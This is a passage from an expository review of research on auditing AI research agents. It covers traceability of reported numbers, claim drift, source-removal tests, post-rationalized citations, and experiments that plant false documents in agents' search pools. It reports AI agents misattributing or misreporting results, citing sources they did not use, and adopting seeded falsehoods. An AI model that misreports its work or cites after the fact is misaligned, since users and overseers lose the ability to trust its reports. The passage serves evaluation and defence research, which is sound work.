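An agent can also run an experiment properly and then report the wrong number from it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied 135 papers that nine newer agents had written on open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge had already failed 114 of the papers for research integrity, mostly because what they reported didn't match what the agents had done. One paper, for example, claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they matched their code, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values.

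The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper gave a method's overhead as a factor of 1.57, and the only matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Another listed a score for the proposed method that belonged to the method it was supposed to beat. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. The other six numbers were missing from the files, which doesn't prove that the agent invented them, because it may have computed them without saving them.

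The most obvious automated check is to search the files for the reported number. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, so a match is almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1.15. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label it in the file. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set of words in the label, the score is

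(number of words in both) / √(number of words in either × number of words in C)

Suppose a paper states that "K reduced scar area by 31.4%", and that 31.4 appears twice in the result files, once labelled "K scar area reduction percent" and once "runtime seconds". The claim has four words (K, reduced, scar, area) and shares three of them with the first label, which has five. Together they contain six different words, so the first label scores 3/√(6 × 4), or about 0.61. The second label shares no words with the claim and scores 0, below the program's minimum of 0.12. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers, such as 31.2 and 31.6, and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all ten. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar numbers.

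Human labellers could trace 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers that the program certified. In the papers kept aside for a final test, about two in three of all the numbers were traceable, compared with 95% of the certified ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly nine. However, the program certified only 23% of the numbers. Most of those it didn't certify were also traceable (57% in the final test), so a reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would be wrong more than half the time.

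Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, did the same task using the evidence that the human labellers had seen. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, the program and the model agreed in accepting 52 numbers, 51 of which were traceable. Their agreement therefore seems to be much stronger evidence than a second AI judge's approval, probably because a program that counts matching words makes different mistakes from a language model.

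Spot checks can miss this kind of error. One agent, also built on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote papers that the AI judge rated almost as highly as those of the second-best agent. However, the program certified only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for the second-best. The judge made only two or three traceability checks per paper, mostly on headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reported its headline numbers more carefully than the others, but say they would need more labelled numbers from it to confirm this.

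A traceable number can still be meaningless. If the script that added noise to 0.85 had saved its output under a clear label, this program would have accepted the 85.5% success rate. Someone also has to check that the code ran the experiment that the paper describes.

### Claim drift

An idea can change several times between the first literature search and the final paper. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the evidence it relies on. They look for it in three relations.

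- **Evidence to idea:** the sources report what the system took from them, under the same conditions, and the system marks its new inferences as its own.
- **Idea to implementation:** the design that the system tested is the one it describes.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim's scope and certainty.

The first relation applies to the record for K, where a system would have drifted if it had presented step 3 as a finding of paper A. An early version of a traffic-forecasting study shows how the second relation can fail. The plan was to add corrections to an existing forecasting model, but the system replaced the model instead. The system would have drifted if it had credited the result to the planned corrections, but not if it had changed the description to match the test.

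The researchers count D claims with a confirmed mismatch, U claims that the auditor could not verify, and N claims to which the relation applies. The audit claim drift rate is

(D + U) / N

XCIENTIST is a research system that keeps source passages, design changes and test results connected. Its developers audited it against three other systems on three computing tasks, calculating one rate for each combination of task and relation. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in every comparison. Its nine rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, while the other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%.

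The formula adds D and U, so a high rate can mean false claims or poor records. The table totals the published counts for each system. A claim can appear more than once if several relations apply to it. The last column adds the mismatches from a second review, in which GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on every unverifiable item.

| System | Claims checked (N) | Mismatched (D) | Unverifiable (U) | (D + U) / N | Mismatched after the second review |
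|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8% | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51% | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64% | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 48% | 23 (19%) |

In the first audit, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, just under 1%. Nearly all of the difference in their drift rates came from unverifiable claims. The second review found support for 135 of the 198 unverifiable items, so most of the original "drift" was due to missing records. It also found more mismatches in the other systems than in XCIENTIST, which suggests that the first audit had missed some real errors because of poor records.

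XCIENTIST's makers defined the measure, chose the tasks and ran the audit, with a language model doing most of the judging. They also built XCIENTIST to keep the records that the audit looks for. Each system was judged on its own claims, which may have differed in difficulty. Human reviewers checked 20 selected items, kept 14 labels and changed six to "supported", partly because they could find evidence that the automated audit had not seen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't estimate how often claims drift across independent runs, or show which part of XCIENTIST was responsible for the difference. An outside group would have to repeat the comparison before anyone could rely on the size of the gap.

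### What readers do with the links

Links to sources help only if readers act on them. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested this with 26 NASA scientists and engineers, who each edited two language-model drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about the drafts' four source papers. For one draft, clicking on a passage in the chatbot's answer opened the matching source text, much as in commercial tools. For the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answers and papers into claims, paired those that matched, and listed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

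With PaperTrail, people's trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015), but they didn't edit its text significantly more. Reliance, measured by how much of the draft each person kept, was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.313), where 1 means no edits.

Effort may be one reason, since participants had about 20 minutes for each task, waited around 90 seconds for an answer, and rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The researchers also suggest that its openness may have reassured some people while alarming others. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Its measure also ignores whether an edit was an improvement, so someone who checked a correct sentence and left it alone counts as relying on the model. A better test would be to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many each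 group fixed.

If readers have too little time to use the links, an auditor could show them only the claims whose links fail. For K, the auditor would put steps 3 and 4 at the top of the report.

### True sources, used sources and true claims

A claim may be false even when every link is sound. Papers A and B could both be right about E while K does nothing for nerves. A paper may also contain a mistake, and an auditor who only compares the claim with the paper will label a faithful report of that mistake "supported". A claim with a broken link may still be true, because the system might cite the wrong paper for something that another paper establishes.

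In the evaluation of Kosmos described earlier, the scientists repeated the analysis or searched the literature themselves instead of checking the cited code and papers. The evaluation therefore measured something closer to truth than to citation quality, and a statement could pass even if its citation was wrong. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall, but a much smaller share of those that interpreted data and literature together. They could at first answer "unsure", but the final labels were only "supported" and "refuted", so the overall figure is not directly comparable with those from audits that have an unverifiable category.

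Every statement in a Kosmos report links to its source, but scientists refuted about one in five of the statements they judged. Mitchener and colleagues describe a typical discovery as a chain of 25 claims. At that rate, about five would be wrong, and if errors were independent, the chance that all 25 were right would be 0.794²⁵, or about 0.3%. Some errors would not affect the conclusion, but a reader has to work out which ones do. The researchers acknowledge that they can trace every claim but have no reliable automated way to tell whether it is accurate, new and important.

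A link also doesn't show that the system used the source. A model can write a sentence from memory and then search for a paper to cite, and the citation may still pass all five questions. For example, the model may have learned in training that someone had already proposed K for scarring, and found papers A and B afterwards. The links would look the same as if the system had worked out the connection from the two papers. To tell the difference, researchers can remove paper A or B and run the system again.

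## Removing sources to see what a claim depends on

If removing paper A doesn't change how often the system generates the claim that K reduces nerve scarring, the claim probably doesn't depend on paper A. Researchers call this test source removal, or ablation.

The same system can produce different claims from the same sources, so researchers have to compare how often the claim appears over many runs. Write p(S) for the share of runs that produce it when the system has the set of sources S. Then

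necessity of source s = p(all sources) − p(all sources except s)

A source is necessary if this difference is large. A set of sources T is sufficient if p(T) is about as high as p(all sources) and well above p(no sources).

Before the new runs, researchers fix the claim and a rule for deciding which outputs match it. "K limits fibrosis after nerve injury" should probably count as the same claim, and "K may affect nerve repair" should not. Whoever applies the rule shouldn't know which sources a run had. The researchers then run the system many times with all its sources, with none, with each one removed in turn, and with chosen subsets.

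### Three papers, eight conditions

With three papers there are only eight possible sets, so researchers can try them all. These results are invented.

| Sources supplied | Runs that produce the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A | 10% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 5% |
| A and B | 80% |
| A and C | 10% |
| B and C | 10% |
| A, B and C | 80% |

Removing either Paper A or Paper B from the full set cuts the rate from 80% to 10%, so both are necessary. Together they are sufficient, because adding or removing Paper C never changes the rate.

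The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, combines all eight results into one number per source. Imagine giving the system its papers one at a time, in random order, and crediting each paper with the change in the claim's rate when it arrives. Three papers can arrive in six orders. In three of them A arrives before B and raises the rate by 0.05. In the other three it arrives after B and raises the rate by 0.70. Its Shapley value is the average,

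(3 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.70) / 6 = 0.375

By the same calculation, B also gets 0.375 and C gets 0. The values add up to 0.75, the whole rise from 5% to 80%.

A single run per condition could easily give the wrong answer by chance. If the claim appears in 80% of runs with or without C, then in 16% of paired runs (0.8 × 0.2) it would appear with all three papers but not without C, making C look necessary when it has no effect. Twenty runs per condition would usually be enough to tell 80% from 10%. Telling 80% from 70% would take nearly 300 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

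### When a source has a copy

Now suppose that, along with A and B, the system has A′, a review article that repeats paper A's finding. If researchers remove only A or only A′, the other still reports the finding, so the claim still appears in 80% of runs. Researchers who remove one source at a time would conclude that neither is necessary, even though the claim needs the finding that both report.

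*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem in dividing royalties, where two owners of nearly identical data would both score close to zero. Shapley values handle this better because each copy is added before the other in some of the orders. Here, A and A′ get 0.133 each and B gets 0.483. But the copies' combined credit is 0.267, less than the 0.375 that A had by itself, and B's credit rises even though the system uses B as before. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) presents this penalty for repetition as an advantage because it encourages authors to write something new, but it distorts the results for someone checking a claim. The simplest remedy is to treat A and A′ as one source and remove them together, which cuts the claim's rate to 10%.

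Copies of a needed fact are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In 19.5% of the questions in one test sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the places that the benchmark's makers had marked. Financial reports were affected most, with copies for 14 of 26 questions. When the researchers hid only the marked places, models still answered most of the questions with copies correctly. Between 41% and 56% of the models' originally correct answers stayed correct at this step but became wrong once the researchers hid every copy they had found.

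Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 32 correct answers, 53% stayed correct even after every known copy of the fact was hidden, so the model must have known or guessed them, or found a copy that the researchers had missed. Human reviewers found copies in 2 of 15 questions that the annotator, a language model, had labelled free of them. Yuan and colleagues also point out that hiding every copy shows whether an answer depends on a fact, but not which copy the model read. The scientific literature probably has at least as much repetition as these documents, since one result may appear in a preprint, a journal article, several reviews and the introductions of later papers.

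### Too many sets to try

Each additional source doubles the number of possible sets. Ten sources make 1,024 sets, and 20 make more than a million. Each set also needs repeated runs. Even the eight sets in the example, with 20 runs each, would take a system like Kosmos up to 80 days if it did its 12-hour runs one after another.

Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which sources can be arranged. With 20 sources, 100 orders involve at most about 1,900 different sets of sources. For a system that reads 1,500 papers, researchers could start by removing groups of papers, such as everything about enzyme E, and then split up only the groups the claim depends on.

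Researchers can also test the removal of a few sets of sources and use the results to fit a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the effect of removing any set. This approach grew out of research on explaining the decisions of language-processing programs. In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues published ERASER, a benchmark for programs that make a decision about a text and mark the words that justify it. ERASER's comprehensiveness score is the drop in a program's confidence when researchers delete the marked words, so a high score means those words were necessary. Its sufficiency score is the drop when they keep only the marked words, so a low score means those words are sufficient.

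Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied source removal to statements that a language model writes from supplied text. They looked for the sentences that cause the model to write a statement, as distinct from those that support it. They deleted random sets of sentences, recorded how likely the model was to write the original statement after each deletion, and fitted a formula that gives each sentence a weight. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the weights for a text of 98 sentences.

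The formula assumes that the effects of different sources add up on a log-odds scale, which fails for a claim that combines two papers. When fitted to all eight conditions in the table, the formula correctly gives A and B equal weights and C a weight of zero. But it understates how much the claim depends on having both A and B. It predicts that the claim will appear in 18% of runs with A alone and 66% with A and B, when the true figures are 10% and 80%.

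Other methods reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model as a stand-in, which makes the results less faithful to the original model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits one surrogate across many examples, so each new case needs little computation. *MaxShapley* (2025) scores how well each source supports each key point of an answer and calculates exact Shapley values from those scores, without removing any sources. A source can support a point that the model generated from its training data, so these values don't show whether the answer depended on the source, though they may be a fair way to pay publishers.

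ContextCite also needs the probability the model assigns to its original wording. A research system runs many searches and programs, and it phrases its conclusions differently each time, so researchers usually have to count matching claims across whole runs instead.

### Citations added afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the source supports the statement and also influenced the model to write it. A model that answers from memory and then cites a matching document gives a correct but unfaithful citation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization and estimate that it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

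Their test adds a few words to a source instead of removing the source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the test with a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

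On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the altered passage in this way, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful. These rates measure how easily matching words attract a citation, so they are only indirect evidence that the model wrote its answer from memory. The planted words also put part of the answer in the cartoon passage, which makes citing it a little less unreasonable.

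Khan and Bhuyan added a control to the original test by running the same passages without the planted words. The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage every time, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. With them, it cited the passage again in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. A source-removal test needs the same kind of comparison, using repeated runs with nothing changed.

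When choosing which sources to remove, researchers should start with a log of every document the system opened rather than the report's citations, which may be incomplete. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave models questions whose supporting documents were known. When GPT-5.2 answered correctly, it cited all the evidence if one document was enough, but only 87% of it on a set of questions that needed two to four. If the system cites paper B for the claim about K but leaves out paper A, researchers should still test the claim with A removed.

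### Fact-checks without their evidence

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide whether a set of sentences supported or refuted a claim, and to list the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. Once the evidence was gone, the model should have answered "not enough information". The table gives the share of each model's original accuracy that remained after the first and fourth deletions. FEVER contains general claims about topics on Wikipedia, and SciFact contains scientific claims.

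| Model | FEVER, after one | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after one | SciFact, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 32% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% | 5% | 26% | under 1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 24% | 2% |

Many verdicts survived the first deletion of the evidence that the models had given for them, probably in many cases because other sentences also supported the claim. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are common, but they attribute the survival mainly to model memory. A verdict from memory should survive four deletions as well as one, and hardly any verdicts on SciFact survived four. The survival rates after four deletions are a better guide to memory, which, judging by those rates, seems to have mattered more for Wikipedia topics than for scientific claims. All four models are old, so the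 pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

The researchers also trained the Llama model on pairs of examples, with the evidence present in one and missing from the other. After the first deletion, this model kept only 1% of its accuracy on FEVER, compared with 89% after ordinary training without such pairs. To pass a removal test, a system needs a way to report that it doesn't know. The ordinary training data left out claims that lacked enough evidence, so the model had little reason to learn that answer, which partly explains the 89% figure.

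### Experiments without their outcomes

A paper contains several kinds of evidence, and researchers can withhold them separately. In *Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026), models judged whether scientific claims were feasible, meaning consistent with established knowledge and open to testing. They saw the claim alone, with descriptions of the source paper's experiments, with its outcomes, or with both. The table shows their accuracy on a set of feasible and infeasible claims.

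| Model | Claim alone | With experiments | With outcomes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 53% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 57% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes help more reliably than experiments, but in this table outcomes raise scores by only about one point on average. Experiments without outcomes clearly hurt four of the five models. Giving a model half of the experiments could be worse than giving it all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48% with half, 19 points lower than with no evidence.

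A second set of claims, all of them feasible, suggests a reason. The same four models did better on this set when they saw the experiments, with GPT-4o's score rising from 79% to 98%. It seems that reading a description of an experiment, whatever its result, made these models more likely to call a claim feasible. That would raise their scores when every claim is feasible, but cause errors on claims that are not. If the same happened with K, a paper that merely described a trial of K on damaged nerves could make the system more likely to claim that K works.

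Average accuracy can't show how much a model relies on its evidence. GPT-5.1 scored 68% without outcomes and 66% with them, but it could have changed its answers on many claims, with the gains and losses nearly cancelling out. A test of dependence has to compare the model's answers to each claim with and without the evidence.

### Research agents without their data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents that write code to analyse biological data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and made altered copies of the data files. In some copies they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene. In others they reversed the evidence so that it favoured a different answer, and in others they made harmless changes such as reordering the cells. The agents had no web access.

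Three agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Repeated runs on the original data agreed 98% of the time, as did runs after harmless changes, so random variation explains little of the results after the researchers removed the evidence. In those runs, the agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

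Zhang and Li then counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing, and changed to match the evidence when that was reversed. By this measure, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. The agent built on Sonnet 5 got every question right but scored 31%, while the one built on the weaker Haiku 4.5 got 87% right and scored 56%.

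The multiple-choice format accounts for some of this, because an agent can reach the correct answer by ruling out the others. When the researchers added an "insufficient data" option, credit for the original answer after removal fell by more than half. The questions also had known answers, which a model may have learned in training. This should happen less often with a new claim.

To test the role of memory, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy with data hardly changed, so the agents could do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs when they saw only codes, but in 58% when they saw the real names. Their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have overridden the data.

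### What else changes when a source goes

Deleting a source also makes the prompt shorter and changes its layout. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict whether drug programmes that had completed mid-stage trials would go further. Each of 286 cases named a gene and a disease and came with a dossier of genetic evidence. Accuracy was 78.3% with the dossier and 83.6% without it. Accuracy was also lower with another case's dossier, or with one full of scrambled numbers, than with no dossier. The extra text may therefore have lowered accuracy whatever it contained, but the real dossiers held so little useful information that the comparison can't show whether it did.

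For K, researchers could replace paper B with an unrelated paper of similar length and format. If the claim appears 80% of the time with B and 10% of the time whether B is removed or replaced, the change in length did not cause the drop. Brilli and Georgila add that researchers should confirm that the test can detect a source that matters. They gave the model a line that was right 95% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 96%.

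The model was so accurate without the dossier because it could answer from the names alone. When the researchers kept the dossier but hid the names, accuracy fell to 53.1%, barely above the 52.1% from always giving the more common answer. They also asked the model, without giving it any evidence, how many drug programmes a commercial database listed for each pair. Its answers correlated with the true numbers at 0.65. Nobody could work out such numbers from biology, so the model had probably seen the records or something derived from them.

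A model that can answer from memory doesn't always do so. In another test, Brilli and Georgila asked 96 questions about passages from papers. With the full passage, accuracy was 99% whether or not the names were hidden. Blacking out everything except the names lowered accuracy to 53%, and hiding the names too lowered it to 40%. Memory seems to have mattered mainly when the evidence was missing. If the claim about K appeared in 60% of runs with no sources, this would show that the model can produce the claim without the papers, but not that it didn't use them when it had them.

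Automated methods that label sources as used or unused can miss the role of memory entirely. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) converts the scores of k sources into shares of the total and treats any source with a share of at least 1/k as used. Since the shares add up to 1, at least one source always counts as used, even if every source had a tiny effect and the claim came from memory. Comparing how often the model makes the claim with and without the sources avoids this problem.

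### Agents that search again

If researchers remove a paper from the files of a system with web access, the system may find a review that reports the same result and still make the claim. To withhold the 2023 paper on phage tails from Google's co-scientist, for instance, researchers would also have to block later articles that summarised it. They should record every page the system opens so that they can spot a substitute afterwards.

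They could instead reuse a recorded search. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), GPT-5.4 received a recorded conversation, including the earlier searches and their results, and could not search again. The researchers changed the order or wording of the documents, and a program checked before each of the 452 trials that everything else was the same. The same method would work for removing source A, because the system couldn't search for a substitute.

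Removing a source from a frozen search record doesn't show how that source affected the rest of the search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an agent's early findings redirect its later queries, its choice of documents and its decision to stop. In an example from *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026), an agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent searched for the name and found the party in another passage. If the first passage is missing from the start, the agent doesn't know whom to look up. But if it is removed from a frozen record that already contains the second passage, the agent may still give the same answer.

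Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured such effects by deleting one document at a time and letting the agent continue from that point. They classified 36% of 23,322 observations as "bridge" documents, which helped the agent but would not have helped a reader who saw only that document and the question. This share may be far too high. The median effect of a deletion was zero, and on average the final answers were very slightly better without the deleted document. Any change to the text can alter what an agent does next and make its answer better or worse, and the study doesn't compare these deletions with harmless edits.

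For K, it makes sense to run both a fresh search without paper A and a frozen replay that lacks only A. If the claim disappears in the fresh search but survives in the replay, paper A probably mattered because it led the system to something else, and the next step is to find out what.

### Dependence and truth

If the claim about K depends on papers A and B, a reader knows which papers to examine, but that dependence alone doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. If paper B reported invented data, the system would still produce the claim in 80% of runs. Even if both papers are right, removing them doesn't test the assumptions the system made to combine their findings.

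Removing sources is more informative when combined with a check of what each source says. If removing a paper makes a claim disappear, but the paper doesn't support the claim, the system has probably misread the paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that such claims are less likely to be accurate. They found that a language model was much better at checking its own statements when given the passages that had influenced them.

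A claim that doesn't depend on any source is harder to interpret. Suppose the system is given no papers, and 60% of its runs still produce the claim that K reduces nerve scarring. Its training data may include a paper that already proposed this, in which case the claim is not new. To check, researchers can ask the system for details that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the dose and the number of rats, and look for a matching study.

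The system may also have made a sound inference from general knowledge, much as a pharmacologist might predict what K does from its chemical structure. It should then be able to set out the argument so that an expert can check each step. Hiding K's name would not help much, because it would also hide information about the compound that the system needs for the inference.

The system may have invented the claim about compound K. To find out, researchers can replace K with each of 100 randomly chosen compounds and count how often the system makes the same claim. If it does so for 55 of them, its output is very weak evidence that the claim is true of K.

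## Placing false documents among the sources

Removing a paper shows whether a claim depends on it, but not whether the system would detect errors in the paper. Researchers can test this by adding a document they know to be false, called a seeded false document, to the sources the system searches. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final output presents the falsehood as its own conclusion.

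Suppose laboratories have measured another compound, M, and found that it doesn't lower enzyme E. Researchers write a paper reporting that it does, put it in a closed pool of sources that nobody else can search, and ask the system whether M lowers E. The system has adopted the falsehood if its report concludes that M lowers E, but not if the report mentions the paper and then gives the measurements that contradict it. A program that searched for the words "M lowers E" might count both reports as adopting the falsehood, so the judge has to read each one, using a rule fixed before the first run. The rule should also cover hedged sentences such as "M may lower E".

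The researchers must be sure that the seeded conclusion is false. A lack of published support isn't enough, since genuine discoveries lack it too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) accepted a conclusion as false only if authoritative evidence directly contradicted it, or if it described something that would have to appear in a complete official record and didn't.

### Two comparisons

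The researchers need runs without the false paper, because the system might make the same mistake anyway. They also need runs with a true paper that is equally new to the system. They could write up an unpublished measurement showing that compound N does lower E, in the same format and at the same length as the false paper. A well-known result wouldn't work, because the model might accept it from memory. The rates in this table are invented.

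| System | Endorses the conclusion with no added paper | With the false paper | With the true paper | True rate ÷ false rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 55% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Second | 0% | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Third | 0% | 5% | 80% | 16 |

The first system accepts most new papers and the second ignores nearly all. Someone who tested only the false paper would rate the second and third systems equally, although only the third can tell the two papers apart. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an endorsement.

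The test is fair only if the system has some way to discover the error. If the pool held nothing else about M, even a careful expert could report only that one paper had found an effect and that nobody had replicated it.

### False answers to 100 research tasks

Zhu and colleagues took 100 tasks from a benchmark for research systems and chose one false conclusion for each. In one task, the user asks how to simulate an electric field acting on a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false conclusion was that a chemistry program released in 2024 has a setting that solves the problem automatically.

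A language model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in the form of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts that appeared to come from institutions of high, medium or low standing. With four formats and five institutions at each of the three levels, there were 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed quality checks. The researchers added these to the systems' search results without publishing anything on the web.

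The researchers tested two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three language models each. With no added document, none of the reports adopted a false conclusion. With one added document, the average adoption rate across the six configurations was 54.7%.

The 0% rate confirms that the added documents caused the systems to adopt the seeded conclusions. It doesn't show that the systems make few mistakes of their own, because those conclusions were so specific that a system would be unlikely to reach one by accident.

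Adding more false documents had little further effect. The average adoption rate rose to 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, then slipped to 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. Placing the false documents first or last in a list of search results also made little difference. Their format mattered more. Documents written as papers had an adoption rate of 61.0%, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. The figure for papers is more relevant to scientific work, where papers are the main source.

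In a separate experiment with up to three documents, the researchers varied when the system first received them. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents arrived with the first search results, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived with the last results before the system wrote its report. When the documents arrived earlier, later searches could still find something that contradicted the false conclusion or pushed it out of the system's notes.

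A system can also have a low adoption rate because its searches miss the false document. Zhu and colleagues therefore split the rate into two parts:

adoption rate = share of runs that retrieve a false document × share of those runs that adopt its conclusion

The equation is exact here because no system adopted a false conclusion without retrieving a document that supported it. The table shows the results with up to three documents formatted as papers.

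| Framework and model | Retrieved a false document | Adopted it after retrieving it | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76% | 55% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51% | 50% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 81% | 76% |
| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 62% | 60% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 68% | 65% |

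The first two rows have similar adoption rates for different reasons. Intern-S1-Pro was much more likely than Qwen3.5-397B to accept a false document as true, but in WebThinker it found such documents less often. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scored highest of the three on a general index of model ability, yet its adoption rate was higher than Qwen3.5-397B's in both frameworks. Stronger models now exist and may behave differently.

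The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial Google system. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as files and left its web search on. Its adoption rate was 27% with one document and 54% with three, and stayed between 50% and 56% with four or five. When the three documents seemed to come from low-prestige institutions, the rate fell to 8%.

DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged all the reports. This could have been a problem, because it had also written the false documents and ran two of the six configurations. But two people who hadn't seen its verdicts labelled 300 of the reports, and their agreed labels matched the model's in all but one case (99.7%). Agreement was probably this high because the false conclusions were so distinctive.

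Zhu and colleagues don't report a comparison with true documents, so their results give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Even if the systems had endorsed every true document, an adoption rate of 54.7% for false ones would limit the ratio to 1/0.547, or about 1.8. Even at that limit, a system's endorsement would be weak evidence that a document of this kind was right.

### Recognising a false document and using it

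Before the main test, Zhu and colleagues had five language models with web search check every document. They kept a document only if all five classified it as misleading, and had it rewritten otherwise. Three of the five models later ran the research systems. Those three had therefore classified every document in the test as misleading when asked about it directly, but they still adopted many of the documents' conclusions while doing research.

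The contrast is striking, but the direct question was easier because it raised the possibility that the document was false and concerned one document at a time. A model that called every document misleading would also have passed the check perfectly, and it's unclear how often the five models would have called a true but unfamiliar document misleading.

If the models can recognise false documents when asked, prompting them to check should help. Zhu and colleagues tried two defences with DeerFlow: an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until reliable sources supported it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. Without either defence, the three models' adoption rates were 60% to 76%. The instruction lowered them to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent to between 20% and 58%.

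Using both defences brought one model down to 15% but left Intern-S1-Pro at 62%, worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, including the false documents, so it could find one of them and take it as confirmation. A second agent with a separate, cleaner set of sources might have done better.

### Stopping at the first answer

*DRNOISE* (2026) shows more clearly how an agent comes to accept a false answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to name the supplier that held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document gives the name, so the agent has to work it out from certificates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct supplier. The researchers then add one short trade article that names the wrong one.

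Each agent attempts every task with and without the false document. The table's last column counts only tasks the agent solved without the document, so those tasks were within its ability.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer on tasks it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
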